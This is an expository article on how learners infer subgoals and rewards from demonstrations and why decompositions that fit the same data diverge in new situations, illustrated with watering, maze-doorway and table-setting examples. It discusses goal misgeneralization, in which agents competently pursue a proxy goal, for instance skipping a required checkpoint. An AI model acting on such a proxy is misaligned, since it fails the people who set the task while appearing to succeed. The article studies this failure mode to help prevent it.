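# Subgoal decompositions that fit the same demonstrations but diverge in new situations

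## Subgoals, demonstrations and indistinguishable explanations

A subgoal decomposition describes a task as a set of intermediate conditions, or subgoals, with a rule for their order and for moving from one to the next. People and machines that learn a task by watching it often have to infer the decomposition, because a recording shows the demonstrator's actions but not the purpose of each one. Often more than one decomposition fits, and two that predict every recorded action equally well may still prescribe different behaviour when an obstacle blocks a path, an object changes place or a step becomes unnecessary. The problem arises in robotics and developmental psychology, and also in AI safety, where it is one way to end up with a system that competently pursues the wrong goal.

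Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. A state is a description of the situation at one moment. An action is what the agent does in a state, and the environment determines how likely each next state is after each action. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state, including states the agent has never met. A demonstration is a recorded run of a task, used to teach a learner, and it contains only the states and actions that occurred in that run, in order.

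Learners use demonstrations in two main ways. Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce the demonstrated actions, while inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward or goal that would make those actions sensible. Inferring the reward is meant to allow transfer. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a copied policy stays tied to the environment it came from, whereas a learner that has the reward can in principle work out what to do in a new environment. This only works if the learner has inferred the right reward.

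Subgoals add structure to either approach. Qiu, Zheng and Zhang (2024), in *Identifying Selections for Unsupervised Subtask Discovery*, give the example of a trip to New York, which breaks down into walking out of the house, getting into the car, driving and catching a plane. They describe each step as an option, a standard device made up of the situations where the step may start, a policy for carrying it out, and a condition for ending it. *HIRL* (2016), which presents a method for long robot tasks, defines a task as an initially unknown sequence of subgoals, each of them a region of the space of possible states. The ending condition matters as much as the list of subgoals, but it tends to get less attention and is easy to get wrong without noticing.

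### Five situations, two decompositions

Suppose that in every recording of a person watering a plant, the person comes in with an empty can, fills it at the tap, walks to the plant and pours. Decompositions A and B both have "the plant has water" as their second subgoal. The first subgoal is "the can is full" in A and "the tap has run into the can" in B. Each decomposition moves to the second subgoal once the first is met. A situation here includes what has already happened in the run.

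| Situation | In the recordings? | Action under A | Action under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. At the door, can empty, tap not yet used | yes | walk to the tap | walk to the tap |
| 2. At the tap, can empty, tap not yet used | yes | fill the can | fill the can |
| 3. At the tap, can full, tap used | yes | walk to the plant | walk to the plant |
| 4. At the plant, can full, tap used | yes | pour | pour |
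| 5. At the door, can full, tap not yet used | no | walk to the plant | walk to the tap |

Two decompositions are observationally equivalent when they give every demonstrated action the same probability. A and B are equivalent in this sense because they agree on all four situations in the recordings. The fifth is a distinguishing situation, meaning one where two decompositions that agree on the demonstrations prescribe different behaviour. The recordings contain no noise or mistakes, but "the can is full" and "the tap has run" become true at the same moment in every run, so no recorded action could depend on one without the other.

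*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) gives a formal version of this indistinguishability for reward machines, which are small automata that record progress through a multi-stage task and give reward according to the stage. Two reward machines are policy-equivalent in a given environment if the best behaviour under each is the same.

### Why more of the same data does not help

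It is natural to hope that a longer recording would settle the matter. Bayes' rule shows why it would not. Write D for the demonstrations. Then

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(D | A) / P(D | B)]

or, in words, the odds after seeing the data equal the odds before, times the likelihood ratio. The likelihood of a run is a product. It has one factor for each action the person took, and further factors for things outside the person's control, such as whether the can was empty at the start. Those outside factors are the same under A and B, so they cancel (this assumes that the demonstrator did not pick the starting situation to make a point). Only the action probabilities remain.

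Suppose the person has two possible actions in each situation, and both decompositions give probability 0.9 to the action they prescribe and 0.1 to the other, a slip. A flawless run of four actions then has probability 0.9⁴, about 0.66, under both A and B, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Each further run multiplies the prior odds by 1, so a learner who starts at 70 to 30 in favour of A is still at 70 to 30 after ten thousand runs. The extra recordings would help the learner estimate how often the person slips, but not decide between A and B.

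One action in the fifth situation can shift the odds between A and B more than all the earlier demonstrations. If the person arrives with a full can and walks straight to the plant, the likelihood ratio is 9, because that action has probability 0.9 under A and 0.1 under B. Odds of 70 to 30 in favor of A then become 21 to 1.

Without such an observation, the choice between explanations has to depend on something other than the data. For a Bayesian learner, that is the prior. Many methods for finding subgoals have no explicit prior and instead rely on a rule for dividing up the recordings. *HIRL* places subgoals where the demonstrated motion changes from one roughly linear piece to another. *Learn2Decompose* (2024), a method for robots that handle several objects, looks for partial descriptions of the scene that recur in the same order in at least 90% of demonstrations. Qiu and colleagues look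 for the smallest set of reusable steps that accounts for all the data. These rules are reasonable, but none of them uses evidence that covers a full can at the door.

The same gap exists for rewards. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) use the term "feasible set" for all the rewards that the data leave equally plausible. They report that most existing methods pick an arbitrary member of that set and treat it as the true reward. They instead choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss across the whole set, though this does not reduce the ambiguity. They acknowledge that even this option's worst-case loss may be too large to tolerate, in which case more informative feedback is needed.

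With neural networks, the deciding factor is harder to inspect because nobody writes it down. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) describe a closely related problem in game-playing agents trained by reward rather than from demonstrations. They argue that the goal such an agent pursues depends mostly on the inductive biases of the model and the training algorithm, meaning their tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others. They expect those biases to favour goals that rest on simpler features or that bring reward more often along the way. This is a plausible guess about a general tendency, but an engineer can't use it to predict which of two particular goals a given network will learn.

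Their paper also distinguishes two kinds of failure in new situations. In goal misgeneralization, the system stays competent but pursues a goal other than the intended one, while in a capability failure it no longer does anything competent. If A is the intended account of the watering task, a robot that carries a full can to the tap, runs the water and then tends the plant shows goal misgeneralization, because it moves skilfully but makes an unnecessary trip.

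### Exact and approximate equivalence

In the watering example the equivalence is exact, because the fifth situation never occurs in the data. Real data sets often contain a little separating evidence, but it may be too rare or too weak to be useful. If one recording in ten thousand starts with a full can, a learner with a thousand recordings has about a 90% chance of having none. Even when separating evidence is common, the two explanations may predict nearly the same thing. Suppose A gives some action a probability of 0.90 and B gives it 0.89. If A is correct, the odds in its favour take about 1,300 observations to double, on average.

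A learner that maximises an average score, as most trained systems do, can fail to learn from rare evidence. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this for agents trained by reward. They compare the true goal with a proxy goal, which is correlated with the true goal in training but may not be later. A level, or layout of a game, is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and training may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If distinguishing levels make up a share α of the training levels, and α is no larger than ε, training may stop at a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. Such a policy loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others,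 so its average shortfall is at most α. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but whether training produces it is an empirical question.

Under standard training on a fixed mix of levels, agents in two of the maze games followed the proxy until about 10% of the levels distinguished it from the intended goal. In a third game, about 1% was enough to prevent this. Langosco and colleagues had earlier used CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the far right end of the level. When they moved the coin to a random place in 2% of training levels, agents became much more likely to go for the coin itself. The threshold evidently varies widely between games, so none of these percentages can be assumed to be enough for another task.

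Exact and approximate equivalence also call for different remedies. When distinguishing levels are rare but present, a training method can find and repeat them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried methods that favour levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score. They used a maze game in which a mouse usually finds its cheese in the corner. When only 1% of levels had the cheese elsewhere, these methods produced agents that went for the cheese, while standard training failed to do so. When no levels had it elsewhere, there were no distinguishing levels to repeat, but a variant that could create them by editing existing levels still succeeded.

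### Ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have known from the start that behaviour underdetermines reward. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sort the ambiguity by its source:

- Constant rewards. If every state pays the same, all behaviour is optimal, so a constant reward is consistent with anything an agent does.
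- Rescaling. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, changes nothing about the best behaviour in any environment. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states express the same incentives as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.
- Behaviour that does not separate rewards. Two rewards with really different incentives can both make the observed behaviour optimal in the one environment where someone watched it.

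Amin and Singh call the ambiguity from constant rewards and rescaling "representational", and regard it as unavoidable and rather superficial. They call the remaining kind "experimental". This kind matters for subgoals because the person with the full can goes in different directions under A and B, whereas changing the units of a reward never changes the action in any situation.

Their illustration is a small maze. From any starting square, the agent takes a shortest route to a square x and stays there. This could mean that only x carries a reward, or that a square y also carries a smaller one and the agent passes through y whenever a shortest route to x allows it. Both explanations fit the agent's choice on every square, so even knowing its full policy in this maze would not decide between them. Observing the agent in the maze with new walls does. In one altered layout, its route shows that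 y is rewarding too. In another, the agent settles for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most four, which roughly indicates how the two rewards compare.

Observing the agent in more environments helps because each one rules out the rewards under which its behaviour there would have been a mistake. If the agent acts optimally, the true reward is never ruled out. Watching the same policy again in the same maze adds no new constraints. For subgoals, the description of the state also has to include the stage of the task. An observer of the watering task who records positions and water levels, but not whether the tap has run, cannot express decomposition B as a reward on states.

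An experimenter who can redesign the environment freely needs few trials. Amin and Singh first have the agent choose between pairs of states in a knockout tournament to find the best and worst states. For every other state, they then offer a choice between staying put and a gamble between the best and the worst, and they adjust the gamble by repeated halving until it is worth the same as staying. One environment can test many states at once, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the precision. In more restricted simulations, where the experimenter could only place walls in a 10-by-10 grid with rewards of up to 10, even the best result from a single environment left an error of more than 5.

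Researchers cannot redesign a kitchen or an economy at will, so later work studies how much a few given environments can reveal about the reward. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider experts who share a reward but act in different environments or discount the future at different rates. One expert's behaviour determines the reward only up to one free number per state. With two experts, the rewards reconstructed from each must match, which gives a system of linear equations with two unknowns per state. If the rank of that system is one less than the number of unknowns, the reward is determined up to a constant added to every reward, which is harmless.

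They also prove that no number of experts is enough to identify the reward if the state includes something that evolves independently of the agent's actions and of everything else in the state, such as the weather. An agent that receives a bonus for sunshine behaves exactly like one that does not. This ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of behaviour as long as the agent can't influence the weather.

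The experiments of Villin and colleagues show most clearly how much the extra environments help. They show that some aspects of a reward cannot be learned from a single environment "regardless of how many trajectories are collected", which is another form of the Bayesian result. They generated random environments with 20 states, gave each method 100 demonstrations, and measured the worst shortfall in return across 1,000 unseen environments. When all the demonstrations came from one environment, inverse reinforcement learning had a worst shortfall of 0.18. Spreading them evenly over ten environments, chosen to be uniformly diverse, reduced it to 0.03. Imitation from one environment had a worst shortfall of 0.15, so inferring a reward was no better than imitation until the demonstrations came from several environments. The environments also had to reveal different information about the reward.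 When all ten revealed the same information, the methods performed about equally well on them.

An environment can be useful even if the task cannot succeed in it. In a maze test, Villin and colleagues let the algorithm choose where to observe the expert, and it often chose mazes whose walls blocked access to every goal. An expert in such a maze moves at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach have the same reward.

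## A doorway that every demonstrated route passes through

A small maze is enough to work through the problem with exact numbers. The maze is a grid of seven columns and seven rows, with each square written as (column, row). Column 4 is a wall with one opening, at (4,4). The demonstrator starts at (1,4), the goal is (7,4), and each move goes one square up, down, left or right.

```
row 7   .  .  .  #  .  .  .
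row 6   .  .  .  #  .  .  .
row 5   .  .  .  #  .  .  .
row 4   S  .  .  D  .  .  G
row 3   .  .  .  #  .  .  .
row 2   .  .  .  #  .  .  .
row 1   .  .  .  #  .  .  .
```

The shortest route takes six moves straight along row 4, and two decompositions predict it. The doorway-first decomposition has the opening as its subgoal until the agent has stood there, and then the goal. The goal-only decomposition has just the goal.

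The opening is a bottleneck state, meaning that every route from the start to the goal must pass through it. Hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a long task in pieces, often uses bottlenecks as subgoals. *Enhancing Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning through Change Point Detection in Time Series* (2025) gives doorways between rooms as the standard example and explains that algorithms find bottlenecks by comparing how often the agent visits each state in successful and failed runs. The survey *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) describes how each bottleneck then gets its own reward and the agent trains a separate policy to reach it. Existing methods could therefore easily produce the doorway-first decomposition.

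Using the doorway as a subgoal is reasonable for speeding up learning, since a doorway is a useful waypoint whether or not anyone cares about it. It becomes a mistake when a learner assumes the doorway is something the demonstrator wanted. The squares on either side of the opening, (3,4) and (5,4), are also bottlenecks, so the map does not distinguish the opening from its neighbors.

### Why crossing the wall reveals nothing

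Write d(x, y) for the length of the shortest route from x to y, and w for the doorway. For any square s in the left room and any goal g in the right room, every route passes w, so

d(s, g) = d(s, w) + d(w, g)

The last term is the same for every s, so each move up to the doorway changes the demonstrator's distance to the doorway and distance to the goal by the same amount. From the doorway onwards, both decompositions aim at the goal. Each room has 21 squares, which makes 441 pairs of a start on the left and a goal on the right, and the two decompositions agree on all of them. By the Bayes argument given earlier, recording all 441 would not change the odds.

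The two decompositions behave differently on the same map if the agent starts on the goal's side of the wall. From (5,4), goal-only walks two squares to the goal at (7,4), while doorway-first steps back into the doorway and then walks to the goal, which takes four moves. A demonstrator who always starts in the left room never shows this case.

Perhaps a less than perfect demonstrator would give more away by wandering. The usual model here is a maximum-entropy demonstrator, who may take any route, with a probability proportional to exp(−βL) for a route of length L. A large β means a careful demonstrator. Let Z(x, y) be the sum of exp(−βL) over all routes from x that stop on first reaching y, with β large enough for the sum to be finite. Every route from s to g splits at its first arrival in the doorway into a piece of length L₁ and a piece of length L₂, so the sum factors:

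Z(s, g) = Z(s, w) × Z(w, g)

The goal-only decomposition gives the route probability exp(−β(L₁ + L₂)) / Z(s, g). The doorway-first decomposition gives it exp(−βL₁) / Z(s, w) for the first piece, times exp(−βL₂) / Z(w, g) for the second. The two probabilities are equal, so even a very erratic demonstrator's routes can't show which decomposition they used.

The factoring requires that every route pass through the doorway. Chebotarev (2010) proves in *The graph bottleneck identity* that, for several ways of weighting routes, the weights multiply this way at a point if and only if every path contains that point. Kivimäki, Shimbo and Saerens (2012) give the matching result for a noisy walker much like this one in *Developments in the theory of randomized shortest paths*. Their distance measure, based on −(1/β) log Z, adds up at a point exactly when all paths go through it.

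Chebotarev notes that ordinary shortest distances have only half of this property. They add up at a bottleneck, but they can also add up at a point that some routes avoid. With a second opening at (4,1) and the same start and goal, the shortest route still runs through (4,4), so a flawless demonstrator still fits both decompositions. A noisy demonstrator no longer fits both, because the goal-only decomposition allows an occasional route through the lower opening that avoids (4,4). However, such routes are so rare that they provide very little evidence. If each extra move makes a route ten times less likely, the 100 shortest routes through the lower opening, at 12 moves each, are together one ten-thousandth as likely as the straight route.

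Even with a single opening, discounting can also make behavior under goal-only differ slightly from behavior under doorway-first. Many models assume that the demonstrator values a reward k moves away at γᵏ times its full size, with γ a little below 1, and chooses each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its value. Since the goal lies three moves beyond the doorway, every value in the left room under goal-only is then γ³ times the value under doorway-first. This shrinks the differences in value between moves without changing their ranking, so a demonstrator heading for the goal should choose a worse move slightly more often than one heading for the doorway.

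With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 and β = 200, the correct first move has probability 0.843 under doorway-first and 0.834 under goal-only. A learner would have to watch that choice about 1,800 times, on average, for the odds in favor of the correct decomposition to double. It would also have to know the demonstrator's reward for standing in the doorway, because the difference would vanish if that reward were 0.97 rather than 1.

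### Changing the map

| Openings | Start | Goal | Doorway-first | Goal-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4,4) | (1,4) | (7,4) | 6 moves | 6 moves |
| (4,4) | (5,4) | (7,4) | 4 moves | 2 moves |
| (4,4) and (4,1) | (1,1) | (7,1) | 12 moves | 6 moves |
| (4,1) only | (1,4) | (7,4) | never finishes | 12 moves |

Suppose the demonstrator wanted only to reach the goal. When there are two openings, an agent that learned to go to the doorway first climbs three rows to the old doorway and comes back down on the other side, which is a mild case of goal misgeneralization. When a wall fills the old doorway, the same agent never gets past its first subgoal. An observer could easily mistake this for a capability failure, but the agent can navigate and its subgoal is wrong.

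Now suppose the doorway has a badge reader and everyone must check in there. The recordings are identical, but the goal-only decomposition is now wrong. With two openings, its agent reaches the goal in six moves without checking in. With the old doorway filled in, it reaches the goal in 12 moves, again without checking in, when it should have stopped and reported a problem. This error is probably harder to catch than the needless detour, because the agent always reaches the goal and sometimes does so faster than it should.

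A tester who added a second door but picked starts and goals at random would mostly see the two decompositions agree. In the grid with two openings, only 54 of the 441 pairs of start and goal (12%) have a strictly shorter route through the new one. The two openings tie for another 90 pairs, and for the remaining 297 an agent that takes the shortest route to the goal still uses the old doorway.

### Bayesian subgoal inference

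A statistical method might be expected to at least report this uncertainty. Šošić, Zoubir and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*, infer subgoals from recorded states and actions without fixing their number in advance. The method works as follows:

1. For every square that could be a subgoal, solve the planning problem of getting there, which gives a value to each action in each state.
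2. Rescale those values so that the worst action in a state scores 0 and the best scores 1, and let the probability of an action grow exponentially with its score.
3. Sort the data into groups that share a subgoal. The prior links each state to another one, usually nearby, and states joined by a chain of links form a group. A second version links moments in time instead.
4. Redraw the links one at a time, many times over. A link that would merge two groups becomes more likely if a single subgoal explains their actions well compared with a separate subgoal for each.
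5. Predict an action in a new state by averaging over the sampled groupings and over the subgoals that remain plausible for each group.

The rescaling in step 2 matters a good deal for doorways. An earlier version of the method used the raw discounted values, which Šošić and colleagues show bias the inferred subgoals towards corners, borders and the end of the recording, whatever the demonstrator was doing. They expect the same bias towards "transition states" that an agent must pass through to get from one region to another, such as doorways. A learner using raw values could therefore report the doorway as a subgoal largely because of the shape of the building. Rescaling removes most of this bias. In the seven-by-seven grid it also cancels the factor γ³, so the faint trace disappears and the two decompositions are exactly equivalent again.

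The moves in the left room then fit a subgoal at the doorway or at any of the 21 squares beyond it equally well. Šošić and colleagues found the same ambiguity in a test with walls, where their method spread probability over three whole corridors because a subgoal anywhere in them explained the data equally well.

The merging in step 4 can be worked out exactly here. Assume a flawless demonstrator who picks at random between equally good moves, and treat all 43 open squares as equally likely subgoals beforehand. A subgoal for the first three moves, drawn at random, explains them with an average probability of 22/43. Call the corresponding average for the last three moves R. One shared subgoal for all six moves also gives R, since any square that explains the second half explains the first half perfectly. The ratio that favours merging is therefore

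R / (22/43 × R) = 43/22 ≈ 1.95

Before accounting for the link settings, the method favours a single subgoal by a factor of about two, whether it has one recording or ten thousand. This factor comes from a preference for explanations with fewer free choices, and it would favour the wrong explanation if the doorway really did have a badge reader. People face a similar judgement when they watch someone else. Participants in an experiment reported in *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* (2015) had to weigh whether a person stopped somewhere on purpose or just happened to pass.

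The method recovers subgoals when they affect the route. Šošić and colleagues applied it to a recorded route that headed for several targets in turn on a 20-by-20 grid with a wall of nine squares, and it split the route into three subgoals. But the subgoal for the stretch around the end of the wall could have been almost anywhere in a broad area on the far side.

A checkpoint also needs the version that groups by time, because an agent that starts at (5,4) and has to check in crosses that square twice, first going left and then right. No rule with one subgoal per square can express this.

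Alt, Šošić and Koeppl (2019), in *Correlation Priors for Reinforcement Learning*, later showed why inferring subgoals is still useful. In a grid with walls, a learner that extended the observed actions to unvisited squares could not steer around the walls, while one that extended the subgoals reconstructed the expert's behaviour much better. However, the walls did not move, so the experiment tested new positions on a familiar map but not blocked doorways.

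### Subgoals as selections

Qiu and colleagues instead ask what kind of variable a subgoal is, and compare three possibilities. A confounder influences both the state and the action, as the weather might. An intermediate variable is affected by the state and in turn affects the action. With a selection, the state and action together determine whether the subgoal is met, and the data contain only behaviour that met it. They argue that subgoals are selections, because a traveller's actions affect whether they reach the cinema but not whether it rains.

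Once the hidden variable is known, state and action become independent if it is a confounder or an intermediate, but stay dependent if it is a selection. Qiu and colleagues prove that this dependence is enough to identify a selection, provided that the variable plays the same single role at every step and the statistical dependencies in the data match the assumed causal graph, with none cancelling out by accident. A weaker version of the result allows several kinds of hidden variable at once, but shows only that a selection is among them.

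They checked this on 100 simulated drives, 50 for each of two tasks whose paths cross. As the theory requires, state and action depended on each other given the subgoal (p-value 0.00), and the subgoal showed no sign of affecting the next state once the state and action were known (p-value 0.40). Their algorithm then cut each drive into three parts at the two places where the paths cross.

Those cuts follow from their definition of a subtask, which keeps the set of steps as small as possible but counts two stretches as different steps if they show different behaviour in the same state. Drivers go different ways at a crossing, so the definition has to separate those stretches. In the seven-by-seven grid, nobody does two different things on the same square, so the definition returns a single step, the goal-only decomposition, provided that the maximum length the designer allows covers the whole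 route.

An appendix to the paper discusses nearly the same ambiguity, where an algorithm divides one consistent pattern into finer pieces than desired. The remedy is to penalize the number of pieces, but like the factor of 1.95, this penalty would count against a real checkpoint. The independence tests can't help either, because in recordings that only move right along row 4, the action never varies and so cannot depend on anything.

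In a simulated kitchen, the method learned from demonstrations of two four-step tasks and outperformed three other methods on a different kind of novelty, new combinations of familiar steps. Qiu and colleagues say they cannot yet handle data shaped by both confounders and selections. They suggest that confounders may cause shifts such as a change in how the environment responds to actions. A newly blocked doorway is one such change.

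### Asking about the doorway

If the agent can't tell from the recordings whether the doorway matters, it can ask. Choosing what to ask about is difficult, since any square might matter to someone. Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues narrow the choice in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, 2026) by observing that people leave out of their instructions what they think is unavoidable. In their example, a tourist asks for a plan to get to the art museum. The tourist doesn't know about the metro, and expects to cross the river and walk through the city centre, which they wanted to see. An agent that knows about the metro gets them to the museum without doing either.

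Formally, the user and the agent agree on the states, actions, start and goal, but may disagree about where each action leads. A state that is a bottleneck on the user's map need not be one on the agent's. The unstated subgoals are the bottlenecks on the user's map that the user wants the agent to visit. The agent only needs to know a set of maps that the user might have in mind, not the exact map.

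To find the candidate bottlenecks, the agent tests each state on each possible map by giving it a penalty larger than the reward for reaching the goal. If the best plan still earns a positive total reward, some route to the goal avoids the state, so the state is not a bottleneck. The agent then works out which combinations of candidates it can visit on its own map. If it can visit all of them, it does so without asking any questions.

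Otherwise it has to ask. The paper's main theorem is that the agent minimizes the average number of questions by first asking about the bottlenecks it cannot reach, and only then planning its questions about the rest. The agent can't know whether an acceptable plan exists until it has settled every unreachable candidate, so delaying those questions saves nothing. If the user answers "yes" to any of them, the agent can stop asking, because no plan can then do what the user wants.

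This approach behaves sensibly on the seven-by-seven grid when the user knows only the old map. If the old doorway is blocked, the agent asks whether it has to pass through (4,4). If the user says no, it takes the 12-move route, and if the user says yes, it reports that the task is impossible. If both openings exist and the trip is from (1,1) to (7,1), the agent can satisfy every candidate, so it takes the 12-move route through the old doorway without asking. This gives a user with a badge reader what they need, but adds six unnecessary moves for a user without one. Such doorway-first behaviour is a precaution that seems right when missing a checkpoint is worse than taking a detour, and wasteful otherwise.

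Tulli and colleagues compared their strategy with asking about every bottleneck, in four kinds of small grid world. On four-by-four grids, their strategy averaged 2.0 to 3.3 questions, against 3.7 to 4.8 for asking about every bottleneck. On eight-by-eight grids, it needed 3.2 questions instead of 11.6 in three of the four worlds. The fourth world, a layout of four rooms, was the most like the doorway example, and there both strategies needed 3.2. It had only 1.6 bottlenecks on average, against 5.8 in the maze, so there was little to prune. Scale is also a concern, because the pruning step took more than five minutes on grids of just 64 squares.

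They also ran a study with 54 online participants, who watched two robots and chose which they would buy. One robot asked about every possible location or action, and the other asked a single question about a critical bottleneck. In a tour-guide scenario, participants wanted to pass the port on the way to a museum and believed that a ferry was the only way there. In an office scenario, they wanted coffee and expected the robot to use the dark roast on the shelf. Overall, 68.5% preferred the robot that asked one question (p = 0.009). The share was 71.4% for the tour, where the other robot asked 22 questions. It was 65.4% for the office, where the other robot asked five, and that preference was not statistically significant. The result is good evidence that people dislike long questionnaires, but weaker evidence about whether the single question was the right one, since participants judged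 robots in prepared videos.

The guarantee also depends on users recognising the states they care about when asked, and always answering truthfully and correctly. Tulli and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for simple scenarios and for a first treatment of the problem. In their study, though, participants chose the response that matched the robot's best course of action only 68.1% of the time, and at least 96% answered incorrectly on questions about loading the coffee beans. The researchers take these mismatches as a sign that people picture the task differently from how the robot models it, which is the situation their method is designed for. But some of the mismatches may be mistakes, and the method doesn't guard against those. After a mistaken "no" about the badge reader, the agent would go through the other opening and never ask about the badge reader again.

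## Steps always shown in the same order: table setting and block stacking

In the maze, the wall forces every demonstrator through the same square, but demonstrations can look just as uniform when nothing forces them to. Suppose a robot watches someone set a table four times, each time putting down a placemat (A), then a plate (B), then a bowl (C). The order may be part of the task, perhaps because the bowl has to go on the plate, or it may be this person's habit.

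### Required order or habit

A demonstrator who picks one of the six possible orders at random each time produces A, B, C four times in a row with probability (1/6)⁴, or 1 in 1,296. If the task requires that order, the probability is 1. It is also 1 if the task allows any order but the demonstrator always uses A, B, C. The recordings are therefore evidence against random choice, but not evidence that the order is required rather than habitual.

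The data therefore separate the two explanations only with the help of an assumption about the demonstrator. Suppose the learner thinks that a person who is free to choose has a fixed habit with probability h, and otherwise picks at random each time. Suppose also that all six orders are equally likely in advance, both as a rule and as a habit. Then n identical runs favour a required order over a free one by a factor of

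1 / (h + (1 − h) / 6ⁿ⁻¹)

With h = 0, four runs give a factor of 216, and each further run multiplies it by six. Even a modest suspicion of habit, such as h = 0.2, reduces the factor after four runs to 4.9, and no number of further runs can raise it above 5.

Recordings of other people are more useful. If each person has a habitual order that is independent of everyone else's, four people who all use the same order give a factor of 216. Independence is a strong assumption, though, since people who trained at the same restaurant probably set tables the same way.

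The two explanations come apart when the plate is out of reach at first.

| Situation | Order required | Order a habit |
|---|---|---|
| All three items within reach | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Plate in the dishwasher at first | A, wait, B, C | A, C, then B when it is clean |
| No plate at all | A, then stop | A, C |

A robot that treats a habitual order as required stands waiting with a bowl in its hand, which wastes time but is easy to notice. The opposite error, treating a required order as optional, leads the robot to put the bowl straight onto the placemat, leaving no room for the plate. One recording made while the plate was in the dishwasher would have shown which explanation was right, even if the person had never varied the order before.

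### Inferring rules about time

Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, treat the problem as one of finding the rules that separate acceptable runs from unacceptable ones. They write the rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, and build each candidate formula from three kinds of clause:

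- "Always" clauses state a condition that must hold throughout, such as avoiding collisions.
- "Eventually" clauses state that the agent must complete a subtask at some point.
- "Before" clauses state that the agent must not complete one subtask until it has completed another.

The learner starts with a prior over formulas and updates it as demonstrations come in. Shah and colleagues offer three priors for the ordering part. The first allows only formulas that put all the subtasks in a single sequence. The second allows several separate sequences with no constraints between them, and the third allows trees, in which each subtask comes before everything below it. A designer who picks the first prior has already assumed that the table must be set in a fixed order, so the learner can only infer from the demonstrations which order that is.

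The update also needs a likelihood, which depends on how the demonstrator chooses among acceptable runs. The learner usually doesn't know this, so Shah and colleagues use a substitute that depends only on the formula. They treat every clause as equally likely to be true or false, so a run chosen at random would satisfy all N clauses with probability 1/2ᴺ. Because a longer formula is less likely to hold by coincidence, each extra clause doubles the likelihood of a run that satisfies the formula. A run that breaks the formula gets a small fixed value ε.

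This is a form of the size principle, by which each example gives the most support to whichever fitting hypothesis permits the fewest possibilities. Suppose the learner already knows that all three items must end up on the table, which takes three "eventually" clauses. A strict order adds three "before" clauses: A before B, A before C and B before C. Each run in that order favours the strict formula over the unordered one by a factor of 2³ = 8, and four runs together favour it by a factor of 4,096.

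If the demonstrator chose the order at random, the factor would be only 6 per run, or 1,296 for four runs. The substitute overestimates this because it treats the clauses as independent, although the first and third together imply the second. The difference is small with three items, but a strict order of five items has ten "before" clauses, so the substitute gives a factor of 1,024 per run, while random choice among the 120 orders would give 120.

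The effect on the final belief is large. Under the second prior, if each new item starts a separate sequence with probability 1/2, the strict order A, B, C has a probability of about 4% before any demonstrations, and complete freedom has 25%. After four identical runs, the probability of the strict order rises to about 98%. It would rise just as much if the person were following a habit, and the learner would then be confident in the wrong conclusion.

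Shah and colleagues report over 90% similarity between the inferred and true rules in an artificial domain and a real table-setting task. They also applied the method to combat-flying exercises, where its results agreed well with the judgements of an expert acting as mission commander. These are good results for a method that has to choose among so many formulas. But a formula can be more than 90% similar to the correct one and still contain an unnecessary "before" clause, which can make a robot wait for a plate when it could continue with the task.

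What the robot does about a missing plate also depends on conditions that the designer supplies and the method does not learn, so two designers could get opposite behaviour from the same demonstrations and the same inferred order. The agent has to complete the subtask in an "eventually" clause only if that subtask's condition holds at the start of the run. A "before" clause applies only if the condition for the earlier subtask holds at that point. If the designer's condition for the plate is "the plate is within reach" and the plate is in the dishwasher, the robot doesn't have to place the plate or wait for it before placing the bowl. It may then put the bowl down at once and never fetch the plate, even though it has learned the strict order. If the condition always holds, the robot waits for the plate before placing the bowl.

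The 2019 version of the method can learn from runs that a teacher has labelled unacceptable as well as from good ones. Labels help here because they don't depend on how the teacher likes to work. A robot could set the table in the order A, C, B and ask whether the result is acceptable. A person who has never set a table in that order can still answer, and the answer helps settle the one clause in doubt. The best run to ask about is one that the remaining formulas would classify differently, since they would all classify another run of A, B, C the same way.

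Learn2Decompose, the method for multi-object robots, uses its 90% threshold instead of a likelihood. Suppose 38 of 40 runs go A, B, C and the other two go A, C, B. The strict order appears in 95% of runs, so the method keeps it, and the two exceptions have no further effect.

The Bayesian method may well do the same. The natural alternative to the strict order is "A first, then B and C in either order", which all 40 runs satisfy. The strict order has one more clause, so each of the 38 ordinary runs favours it by a factor of 2, while each exception favours the alternative by a factor of 32/ε. Leaving the prior aside, the strict order is still favoured unless ε is below about 1 in 16,000.

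Whether that is the right answer depends on why the exceptions happened. A learner should ignore those two runs if the person was careless, but if the plate was in the dishwasher on those days, they are the most informative runs in the collection. Counting runs or clauses can't distinguish these cases, but a record of where the plate was at the start would help a good deal.

### Reward machines

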